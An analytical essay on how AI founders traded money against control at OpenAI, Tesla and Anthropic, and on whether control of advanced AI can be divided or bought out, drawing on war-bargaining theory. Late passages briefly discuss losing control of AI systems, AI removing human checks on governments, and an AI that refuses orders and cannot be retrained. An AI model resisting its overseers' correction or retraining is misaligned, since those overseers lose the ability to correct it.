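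## What have founders of AI companies done when money and control came apart?

Drexler's argument is about how rivals would behave if they expected enormous wealth. The founders of AI companies already expect it, and some have had to bargain over who would be in charge. Shares usually bring both money and votes, so a founder who asks for more shares may want either. But emails, pay plans and legal filings from OpenAI, Tesla and Anthropic partly separate the two.

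### The 2017 dispute over OpenAI

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, started OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 with Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others, and gave it about $38 million. By 2017 the founders thought they would need billions to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can match people at most tasks. They agreed that a for-profit company could raise the money, and spent six weeks negotiating over who would own and run it.

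OpenAI (2024) published many of the emails while Musk was suing the company, so the selection and commentary favour OpenAI. But Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the most important exchange from the court record, and the wording is nearly identical to OpenAI's version.

Musk first suggested that he should have 90% of the equity and later always asked for a majority, according to Altman's testimony as reported by CTV News. He also wanted to be chief executive and to appoint four directors, while Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would have one seat each. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 or perhaps 16 members. His share of the seats would fall as follows:

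4/7 = 57%, 4/12 = 33%, 4/16 = 25%

Musk called 25% his minimum comfort level and said that if everyone else they invited onto the board opposed them, they should probably lose. Someone who wanted permanent control would have had little reason to propose this. But under the terms in the same email, all but one of the existing directors had to approve each new member. His four directors could therefore have kept the board at seven indefinitely, so he would have lost control only if he remained willing to give it up.

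Musk and Altman disagree about whether Musk would have given up control of OpenAI. Altman told the court in 2026 that Musk refused to sign a contract to give it up later. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that when the other founders asked what would happen if he died, Musk said that perhaps he should pass control to his children. Musk testified that his majority stake would have shrunk as new investors arrived. He compared it to his stake in Tesla, which fell from a majority to about 15%, according to Ortutay's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* (2026).

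There are also several accounts of why he wanted control:

- Musk thought his equity should reflect the fact that he was OpenAI's biggest backer. Investors who supply most of the money often expect most of the votes.
- By OpenAI's account, Musk said he didn't care about equity personally but needed $80 billion for a city on Mars. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) adds that he said he needed full control because he had been "burned" by not having it before.
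- Altman testified that Musk didn't trust other people with important decisions, and had made it a rule to join only ventures that he controlled, according to Quartz (2026).

On 20 September 2017, Sutskever and Brockman wrote that they would happily give up their equity and personal control, and make themselves easy to fire, if working with Musk required it. But they would not accept a structure that could leave him in sole control of AGI. They pointed out that Musk feared an "AGI dictatorship" under Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. Musk ended the negotiations the same day and said he would stop funding OpenAI unless the two firmly committed to staying.

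In the same email, Sutskever and Brockman admitted that they had not pressed Musk about control earlier because they expected a financial return within two or three years and thought their equity was good enough. The prospect of money made them care less, for a while, about who was in charge. They changed their minds when they thought about what Musk's control could mean for the rest of the world, a worry that a larger stake would not have removed.

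Musk gave the jury a less flattering explanation. He said his co-founders wanted as much of the company as possible for themselves (Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026)). There is some support for this in Brockman's private notes from November 2017. He wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out", but also that it would be wrong to turn the nonprofit into a company without Musk. Brockman did not have to give up the money, and his stake was worth about $30 billion by the time of the trial, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

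Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018. OpenAI says it offered him equity several times after setting up a for-profit arm in 2019, and that he always declined. He may have declined because the equity came without control, or because he thought it was nearly worthless. In December 2018 he had written that OpenAI had no chance of mattering beside DeepMind without a dramatic change. He may also have objected to the for-profit arm or wanted to avoid a conflict with Tesla's AI work.

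In February 2025, Musk and a group of investors offered $97.375 billion in cash for OpenAI's operating assets, and Altman turned them down (Fortune, 2025). The bid shows that Musk still wanted the company, but not that he would lose money to control it, since OpenAI's valuation was $852 billion fifteen months later. Altman's refusal doesn't show that he put control ahead of money either, because the price turned out to be low and he had no direct stake to sell.

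In a lawsuit filed in 2024, Musk accused Altman and Brockman of betraying the nonprofit's mission and enriching themselves. In May 2026 an advisory jury decided after two hours that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims. Musk said he would appeal. The jurors answered only the questions about the time limit (The Decoder, 2026), so the verdict did not settle whose account of 2017 is right. Much of the evidence about each side's motives still comes from its opponents.

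### Musk's votes at Tesla

Tesla makes cars, but Musk expects its future to depend on AI and humanoid robots. According to Meridian Compensation Partners (2025), he said publicly that he would stay only if he had at least 25% of the votes. He also wanted assurances about an earlier pay award that a court had struck down, and suggested that he might otherwise pursue other interests that gave him more influence.

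Tesla's board proposed giving Musk up to $1 trillion in shares if the company met a series of targets, including a market value of $8.5 trillion. The award could raise his stake from 13% to nearly 29% (Fortune, 2025). Shareholders approved it in November 2025.

Musk told investors that he wasn't going to spend the money from his pay award but wanted a strong influence over the "robot army" Tesla might build. He wanted a voting share in the mid-20s per cent, according to Gizmodo's *‘Corporate Terrorists’ May Stand in the Way of Elon Musk’s Trillionaire Status*. He said that would give him enough influence, but "not so much that I can't be fired if I go insane" (Bloomberg's *Musk Hijacks Tesla Earnings Call to Vouch for His Pay Plan* (2025)). In an interview that Tesla included in a regulatory filing, the company's chair, Robyn Denholm, agreed that the award was about votes rather than dollars.

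The people who made these statements were asking shareholders to approve a trillion-dollar award, and a wish for influence probably sounded better than a wish for money. Denholm had earned hundreds of millions of dollars from her work on the board. SHARE (2025), which urged investors to vote against the plan, objected that most of the directors had close ties to Musk and would have too much discretion over his pay.

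Musk's 2017 email about OpenAI's board makes his explanation more credible. In it, he had already named 25% as the least influence he was comfortable with. No Tesla pay award depended on that email, so he probably didn't invent the figure to justify one.

Still, we can't tell from the award how much money Musk would give up for votes, because every share he earns brings him both. A better test would be to offer him a share with many votes and no financial value, and see how much of the award he would exchange for it. Stock exchange rules make it hard for a listed company to create such a share, so the fact that Tesla did not offer one is weak evidence of what he would have accepted.

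In October 2026 the boards of Tesla and SpaceX, which now owns Musk's AI company xAI, formed special committees to explore a merger, according to *Tesla and SpaceX take first step towards merger, would dilute all shareholders* (Dow, 2026). Mullick (2026) reports in *SpaceX-Tesla merger could provide 56% voting control for Elon Musk* that a merger could give Musk a majority of the votes without triggering the trillion-dollar award. The other shareholders could then no longer outvote him, which would weaken the safeguard he described a year earlier. But the boards may decide against a merger, or they may pursue one for business reasons, with Musk's majority as a side effect.

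### Anthropic's special shares

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes five classes of stock. The table shows four of them.

| Class | Holder | Financial value | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and others | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total |
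| F (a single share) | A company owned by seven co-founders | None | 50.1% on almost everything shareholders decide |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires them |
| T (a single share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects a majority of the board |

Each of the seven founders owns about 240 million Class A shares and has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. The filing also mentions a block of 846.8 million shares that makes up about 5% of the company, which gives a rough idea of how much the founders own:

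All shares: 846.8 million / 0.05 ≈ 16.9 billion

Founders' stake now: 7 × 240 million / 16.9 billion ≈ 10%

After the pledge: 10% × 0.2 ≈ 2%

The founders could therefore own about 2% of Anthropic and still have a majority of the votes on most questions. If votes were proportional to shares, they would lose most of their voting power by giving away their equity.

Under logarithmic utility, giving away 80% of a fortune lowers satisfaction by 1.6 units (the natural logarithm of 5), far more than participants gave up for power in the six-country experiment. But the founders could have kept both the money and control, so they are not giving up one in return for the other. If they keep the pledge, it is better evidence that they value other causes above a larger fortune. It may also bring them the influence that large donors have.

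It is unclear whether keeping control cost the founders money. Wasserman found that startups were worth less when their founders kept control, and investors might likewise pay less for shares that give them little say. Figures compiled by the finance professor Jay Ritter, which Lichtenberg cites, seem to conflict with this. Since 1980, shares in technology companies that went public with more than one class of stock have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over three years, while shares in those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Perhaps only founders of very promising companies can insist on having more than one class. The higher returns could also mean that investors paid too little when the companies went public, which would have cost the founders money.

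The founders' control has limits. If most of them can't agree on how to use the Class F share, its votes follow the split among Class A shareholders. The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the holding company for 90 days. The trust chooses most of the directors, so the founders can't do so through that share. Its trustees include Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve. No single founder would have the kind of control that Sutskever and Brockman feared Musk would get.

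These limits may be weaker than they look. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely, and that together with the employees they can overrule the trust. In the filing, Anthropic warns Class A shareholders that they generally won't be able to affect the outcome of any vote. Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, reports that Mann won't share this control, although Anthropic says it is still fair to call him a co-founder.

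In its filing, Anthropic appeals to its mission, though Mowshowitz thinks it also tries hard to sound like a normal business. Popular AI (2026) argues in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the arrangement could protect long-term research from investors who want quick returns, but that it also leaves a small group to decide how safe Claude should be and what people may use it for.

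### OpenAI's principles and its own governance

In April 2026, after someone reportedly threw an incendiary device at his house, Altman wrote a blog post about the conflicts between AI companies. PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it* quotes him as saying that AGI has a "ring of power" dynamic that "makes people do crazy things". The ring in *The Lord of the Rings* is used to dominate others and corrupts most people who touch it. Altman said he was comparing the ring to the idea of "being the one to control AGI", not to AGI itself. He added that OpenAI wanted a voice but not all the power.

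Altman has seen these conflicts up close, so his view that control itself tempts people in the industry deserves some weight. But he was also describing his competitors, and a month later he testified against one of them.

On 26 April, the day before the trial began, Altman (2026) wrote in *Our principles* that OpenAI would resist letting AI "consolidate power in the hands of the few", and that democratic processes, not just AI laboratories, should make the key decisions. But he could imagine periods when OpenAI would have to give people less power to make society more resilient. He also wrote that the company could change its principles as long as it was open about doing so.

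OpenAI's structure divides authority to some extent. A nonprofit foundation controls the company. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, OpenAI's lawyer told the jury that the foundation had roughly $200 billion in assets and that two state attorneys general oversaw their use. Altman has no direct equity, only an indirect interest through the startup incubator Y Combinator. Like Anthropic's founders, he has much more authority than his ownership would normally give him.

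But the public doesn't elect the foundation's directors, and users have no vote on what OpenAI's models may do. The same is true of Anthropic's trustees and Claude's users. Neither company's structure would meet the standard in Altman's principles, although Anthropic's more explicitly guarantees that its founders will keep control.

OpenAI's directors fired Altman, the chief executive, in 2023. Former directors testified that they had acted because of a pattern of behaviour involving his honesty, candour and resistance to oversight. Employees protested, Altman returned within five days, and two of the directors who had opposed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, lost their seats. The employees may have saved the company from a bad decision, but the board's legal right to remove Altman was not enough to keep him out.

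Altman called his removal an "incredible betrayal" and said he had seen years of work about to be destroyed. He may have wanted his job back to protect that work, a motive that has little to do with money and need not reflect a love of power. But in 2017, Sutskever and Brockman told him they didn't understand why the CEO title mattered so much to him, because his stated reasons kept changing.

### Why the founders wanted control

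Much of this behaviour is ordinary in technology companies. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of stock, as did 41% of all companies that went public there. Founders who aren't trying to build AGI also want to keep their votes. This is a good reason not to read too much into Anthropic's structure or Musk's wish for a quarter of Tesla's votes. But it doesn't explain why so many founders want control, and some may simply like having it.

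Love of power would explain why Musk reportedly refused to promise in writing that he would give up control, and why Anthropic's founders will keep a majority of the votes after giving away most of their shares. It explains less well Musk's plan to reduce his share of the board to a quarter, or the authority that Anthropic's founders gave the trust. Unlike in the experiments, a taste for power can't be isolated in these cases, because all founders of AI companies also care about what their companies do.

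Everyone involved also claimed to be protecting a mission. At the trial, Musk presented himself as the defender of OpenAI's original safety mission, while Altman said that Musk had wanted both profit and control, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Such claims are easy to make. Sutskever and Brockman's offer to give up their equity and job security is stronger evidence of sincerity, because they made it in private and Musk could have accepted it. But even a founder who sincerely believes in a mission may be unwilling to share control. If she thinks that only she can be trusted with AGI, she will hold on to control as firmly as a founder who enjoys giving orders.

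Of the possible motives for wanting control, distrust of rivals has the best support in the founders' private emails, which they wrote years before they were trying to win a lawsuit. In 2015, Altman told Musk that if someone was going to build AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In 2017, Musk was worried about Hassabis, while Sutskever and Brockman were worried about both Hassabis and Musk. Each of them had reason to want a say, even if they didn't want to rule anyone.

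More money would do little about that fear. In 2017, Sutskever and Brockman asked Musk for a structure in which nobody could become a dictator, not for a bigger stake. Such a structure might also have reassured Musk about them, but it would not have satisfied a founder who wanted the final say for its own sake.

These cases probably make founders look more attached to control than they usually are. The emails became public because the negotiations failed and ended in court. A founder who accepts a generous offer and leaves has no reason to sue, so few people will ever read her emails.

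## Can control over advanced AI be divided or bought out?

In 2017 Sutskever and Brockman offered to give up their control of OpenAI, but they would not leave Musk in sole charge of AGI. In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave the classic explanation of how fear like theirs can keep people competing for power, whether or not they enjoy it. He attributes to everyone a "restless desire of power after power" that ends only when they die. Even people who don't hope for greater pleasure and could be content with moderate power seek more, he writes, because they cannot otherwise protect what they already have.

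A woman who wants only the farm she owns might still take land to protect that farm. Raiders could attack from the hill above, so she takes the hill. To hold the hill, she needs the village on the other side, where the raiders gather. Her neighbours would think her insatiable, and a better harvest would only give the raiders more reason to come.

Hobbes counts riches and honour as power too, so his claim covers more than power over others. He says that once kings have made themselves secure, some come to want fame from conquest, while others come to want ease, pleasure or admiration. So even on his account, security would lead some people to stop competing for power.

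Hobbes thought that people's natural passions would lead them back to war unless a visible power enforced their agreements. His remedy was a ruler strong enough to punish anyone who broke one. But nobody could make such a ruler keep his own promises. The same could be true of anyone who had sole control of advanced AI.

### Why a rival might refuse half the world's wealth

War destroys things that both sides value, so there should be some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why rational governments sometimes fail to reach one. One reason is that they hide or exaggerate their strength. Another is the commitment problem, in which a deal would suit both sides but at least one would have reason to break it later. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, though each would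 most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff to enforce a promise of peace, neither can trust the other to keep it.

An offer to buy out a rival's claim to AI faces this problem. Suppose two parties, A and B, have an equal chance of winning a fight over AI, which will raise the world's wealth from 1 unit to 1,000. A fight would destroy a fifth of the new total. On average, then, fighting is worth 400 to each:

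0.5 × 800 = 400

A offers B half of all future wealth, or 500 units, in return for sole control of AI. Both would do better than by fighting. But control would also make A stronger, and might raise its chance of winning a later fight to 95%. If A then stopped paying and B resisted, A could expect to get:

0.95 × 800 = 760

A would therefore never pay more than 240, whatever it had promised. B foresees this and refuses, because it can expect 400 by fighting now. A can't pay the missing 160 units in advance either, because the whole world has only 1 unit today.

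*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that large, rapid shifts in power ruin such deals. If fighting destroys a fraction *d* of the wealth, B refuses any deal that would raise A's chance of winning by more than *d* / (1 − *d*). Here the threshold is 0.2 / 0.8, or 25 percentage points, and sole control raises A's chance by 45 points, so B refuses. If control raised it by only 20 points, A could be trusted to pay up to 440, and B could accept.

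The example treats every unit of wealth as equally valuable. Under the logarithmic utility used earlier to model abundance, B would settle for much less, because a fight puts so much at risk. If losing leaves B with its starting wealth, a certain 20 units (2% of the new wealth) is worth as much to B as a 50% chance of 800. If B also wanted full control as badly as the parties in that model, it would need about 660. A party that wanted control equally badly should be glad to pay that. In theory, then, money can buy out even a strong wish for power, but only if B's share of the new wealth depends on the deal. If B were sure of half the wealth anyway, the other half would not be enough to buy it out.

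Abundance therefore makes the necessary guarantee quite small, at least for parties that want only wealth, but it doesn't make the guarantee believable. If A gained enough control to take everything without a serious fight, B could not count on even 20 units.

Economists have found the same difficulty within countries. The political Coase theorem holds that if bargaining were costless, groups would agree on efficient policies no matter how unequal their power. Daron Acemoglu's *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003) objects that powerful people cannot make binding promises, because no outside body can force them to keep their word. A dictator who is paid to leave can keep both the money and the office, and citizens who agree to pay him after he leaves can stop paying. *The Political Coase Theorem* reports a laboratory experiment in which groups reached better outcomes when players had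 more ways to commit themselves, even when some players could commit more than others and when using these commitments meant redistributing political power.

Some historical evidence supports the theory. The historian A. J. P. Taylor argued that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as an attempt to stop a rival from growing stronger. According to Fearon, German leaders in 1914 worried about the peace they would have to accept once Russia's army had grown, because Russia could not credibly promise to hold back in the Balkans after that. But Fearon doubts that this fear was enough to cause the war. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower wondered whether the United States might have to attack the Soviet Union before it acquired a large nuclear force. The United States never attacked, so even a large shift in power doesn't make war inevitable.

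### Whether control is as indivisible as it looks

Two people can't both have the final say over the same thing. But Fearon notes that even when the issue was which prince should sit on the throne of Spain, the rivals could in principle have taken turns or drawn lots.

Powell goes further and argues that indivisibility never explains war by itself. A fight over something indivisible is a lottery that destroys part of the prize, so both sides would do better with an ordinary lottery at the same odds, just as two companies may prefer binding arbitration to an expensive lawsuit. In the example, drawing lots for all the wealth would be worth 500 to each party on average, compared with 400 for fighting. The obstacle is again commitment, because the loser would have to accept the result and live under the winner.

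Unlike a lottery, dividing control can help both sides keep an agreement, because each keeps some means of punishing the other for cheating. A and B could agree to share the wealth if B kept enough control to stop A's chance of winning from rising by more than 25 percentage points. Someone who cares only about security would value a share of control mainly for this reason.

There are several ways to divide control, and they satisfy different wants. The table gives a rough assessment.

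| Arrangement | How it might work for AI | Security | Personal control | Power over others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetoes | Two governments must both approve the training of a more capable system | Good, while each can really block the other | Some | Only the power to say no |
| Separate domains | Each country runs its own AI within its borders | Good only if each can defend itself | Good for the country, but perhaps not for its citizens | Yes, at home |
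| Rotation | Countries take turns to direct a shared system | Poor if the one in charge can refuse to leave | Mostly during one's own turn | Yes, for a time |
| Votes | Board members or citizens choose the rules | Poor for a permanent minority | Little | A small share each |
| Independent courts | Judges block orders that break agreed rules | Good if officials obey the judges | Good | None, except for the judges |
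| Broad access | Most people can use capable AI for their own purposes | Mixed, because attackers can use it too | Good | Little |

Personal control is the easiest of these wants to satisfy. A business owner who fears that a company will cut off the AI her business depends on needs a court that will hear her case or another supplier, not a seat on the company's board. The experiments on decision rights suggest that many people mainly want to run their own lives, so courts and broad access to AI could remove much of the reason to compete for control.

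80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* recommends spreading AI capabilities among many parties as a check on anyone who tries to seize power, but warns that wide distribution brings its own risks. If anyone could use AI to design a weapon, people would be less secure even though they had more personal control.

A government that wants to rule something might be content with its own domain. Having only a veto would frustrate it, because it could stop others from acting but not make them do what it wanted. None of the six arrangements would permanently satisfy someone who insists on having the final say over everyone. But he doesn't have to be satisfied if the others can keep him too weak to overturn the arrangement.

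### Madison and the experience of sharing power

James Madison, one of the main designers of the American constitution, expected people in government to want more power. *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026) quotes a passage in which he doubted that written limits, which he called "parchment barriers", would be enough to stop them. He proposed setting ambition against ambition by giving each branch the means and the motive to resist the others. A senator who loves power then has a selfish reason to defend the Senate against the president. This approach doesn't depend on people getting tired of power, so it could work even if Russell was right that they never do.

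*All Watched Over* (2026), an essay on how to keep AI from concentrating power, credits the United States' success over 250 years to its system of checks rather than the virtue of its presidents. But one country is a small sample, and the system did not prevent a civil war in 1861. Presidents in other countries with similar constitutions have evaded their term limits.

Civil wars are a harder test, because both sides have armies and no government stands above them. They also tend to last. Powell reports that 78 wars between states from 1816 to 1985 lasted about 15 months on average, while 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 went on for at least five years. After a few years of fighting, each side usually has a good idea of the other's strength, so a commitment problem explains why they continue better than bluffing does. Rebels who hand in their weapons also give up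 their means of enforcing the peace terms.

After a decade of killing, Colombia's Liberals and Conservatives agreed to alternate the presidency every four years and divide government posts equally. From 1958 to 1974, each party handed over the presidency on schedule. Both kept their followers, and each could expect another turn. But the pact shut other parties out of the presidency, and several guerrilla movements formed in the 1960s. A deal over AI between the two strongest powers could likewise give both of them security while leaving everyone else without a say.

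Angola's attempt to share power failed. A 1994 peace agreement promised government posts to the rebel movement UNITA, but its leader, Jonas Savimbi, turned down a vice-presidency. He kept many of his soldiers and much of his income from diamonds, and full-scale war returned in 1998. It ended only after government troops killed him in 2002. Savimbi may have wanted the presidency or nothing. He also had reason to be afraid, since government supporters had killed many UNITA members in the capital after the 1992 election. Either motive could explain his refusal, as with presidents who cling to office.

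These two cases fit the theory, though they don't show how often power-sharing works. The Colombian parties could each make trouble if the other cheated, and neither gained a decisive advantage by waiting its turn. In Angola, disarming would have changed the balance of power much more.

### How AI could weaken the existing checks

Madison's system relied on rulers needing many people's cooperation, a need that AI may remove. Ball, who works on OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, argues that rulers have always needed soldiers and police to follow orders, officials to carry out policy, and workers to pay taxes. If machines can do the fighting and administration, and data centres supply the revenue, a government may no longer need to bargain with its people. Ball warns that people could lose their influence even if they kept voting.

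Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* similarly finds that the existing checks on military, intelligence and police powers are weak and that AI could weaken them further. Companies can't easily notice misuse of their models because government contracts often forbid them to keep any data. Legislatures often lack the access and capacity to investigate. And as AI replaces officials, there may be nobody left to refuse or delay unlawful orders.

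Ball doesn't think the answer is to spread power as widely as possible. He compares a good balance to the solar system, in which moons orbit planets and planets orbit the sun, and no body is entirely free of the others' pull. A world in which any malicious person could easily harm millions would be badly balanced, and so would one in which a few companies controlled the economy. Several of his principles bear on personal control:

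- People should keep their autonomy in using AI, even at some cost to security and economic growth.
- Human institutions should keep the leading role in directing world affairs, though they may have to change a great deal.
- When an AI system takes a high-stakes action that affects other people's safety or property, someone should be able to trace it to a responsible person or organisation. In many other settings, people should be free to use AI anonymously.

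Ball writes for himself, not OpenAI, and admits that the principles conflict with one another. They set out what a settlement should protect, but not yet who would enforce it against a government or company that no longer needed anyone's cooperation. In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects governments to take a large role in controlling frontier AI on national security grounds, regardless of what anyone prefers. He therefore looks for security measures that distribute some of the power.

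### If one side gains a decisive lead

The most serious objection to dividing control is that a party with a big enough lead could undo the division. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes how a small lead might grow once AI automates AI research. The leader could then interfere with its rivals' projects and build an economic and eventually a military advantage. At that point no one would be able to enforce a veto or a court ruling against it.

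*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to advanced AI. Its author thinks that if only one country developed superintelligence, it would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that other countries could no longer constrain it. If the leader could guarantee that it would share the resulting wealth, sharing would be a very attractive alternative to risking nuclear war. Since it can't, its rivals may have reason to attack before it develops superintelligence.

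One option is to make a deal before anyone knows who will win. *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* compares this to insuring a house, which must be done before lightning strikes it. While the United States and China are both unsure which of them will win, both should prefer a guaranteed share of future power to a gamble on all of it. The benefit of a deal shrinks as the winner becomes clearer. But the eventual leader would still have to honour the deal when it no longer needed to. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* suggests that repeated rounds of growth, third parties, and new ways for each side to bind itself with AI could help enforce it.

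Moving in small steps might help. Fearon notes that when rivals bargain over something that is itself a source of power, such as territory, war need not follow if they can transfer it gradually. War becomes a danger when even the smallest possible transfer causes a jump in one side's strength. Finland refused to give Stalin a few small islands in 1939 partly because it expected him to use them to demand more. With AI, governments could open one data centre at a time to inspectors and stop if the other side cheated. But small steps would not be possible if a single breakthrough could decide the contest.

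The leader in a race for superintelligence also has its own reasons to accept limits. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions that make such a race attractive also make it dangerous. If the winner would gain a decisive military advantage, rivals who care about survival have good reason to start a war before anyone wins. Racing also makes the winner more likely to lose control of its own system. A government that believes this argument has a strong reason to accept limits, but one that thinks it can win quickly and safely may not believe it.

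Some strategists hope that rivals could deter a bid for dominance by threatening to sabotage it. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that this threat isn't credible because neither side has an adequate way to carry it out without using nuclear weapons.

Other proposals try to prevent anyone from gaining a decisive lead. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research. Because the parties don't trust each other, the plan depends heavily on verification. *Towards mutually assured cooperation* instead proposes bringing rivals into a shared AI programme under international oversight. Both plans leave the parties with roughly equal power, so no party would have to rely on another's gratitude later. The Center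 for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) says the prospects for talks have improved since the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. Talks are still far from either arrangement, however.

Verification is the difficult part, because satellites can help rivals estimate the size of a data centre but can't show which algorithms it is running. In *AI Prospects*, Drexler has proposed "structured transparency" to improve both security and international cooperation. The general idea is to let others check particular facts without seeing everything else. If a country could prove in this way that it was building only defences, its rivals would have less reason to fear it. In May 2025 Drexler argued that uncertainty about how AI will develop makes cooperative security a better bet than trying to win an arms race. Good defences would reassure people who want only security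 or independence, and would make conquest harder for those who want to rule. But they would do little against a lead large enough to overwhelm them.

AI might also make promises more believable. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* suggests that AI systems that can bind themselves more firmly than people can might avoid some common failures of diplomacy. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* mentions better lie detection and superintelligent systems that would refuse to help their own country overpower others. If A had a system that refused in this way, A could no longer stop the payments to B just by ordering it.

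This would work only if B could check how A had trained the system and be sure that A couldn't retrain it. If nobody could retrain it, the system would hold some of the control that the parties were trying to divide. *All Watched Over* objects to that too, arguing that no one, including the AI, should have a monopoly on intelligence, and that a model's good character is no substitute for democracy.
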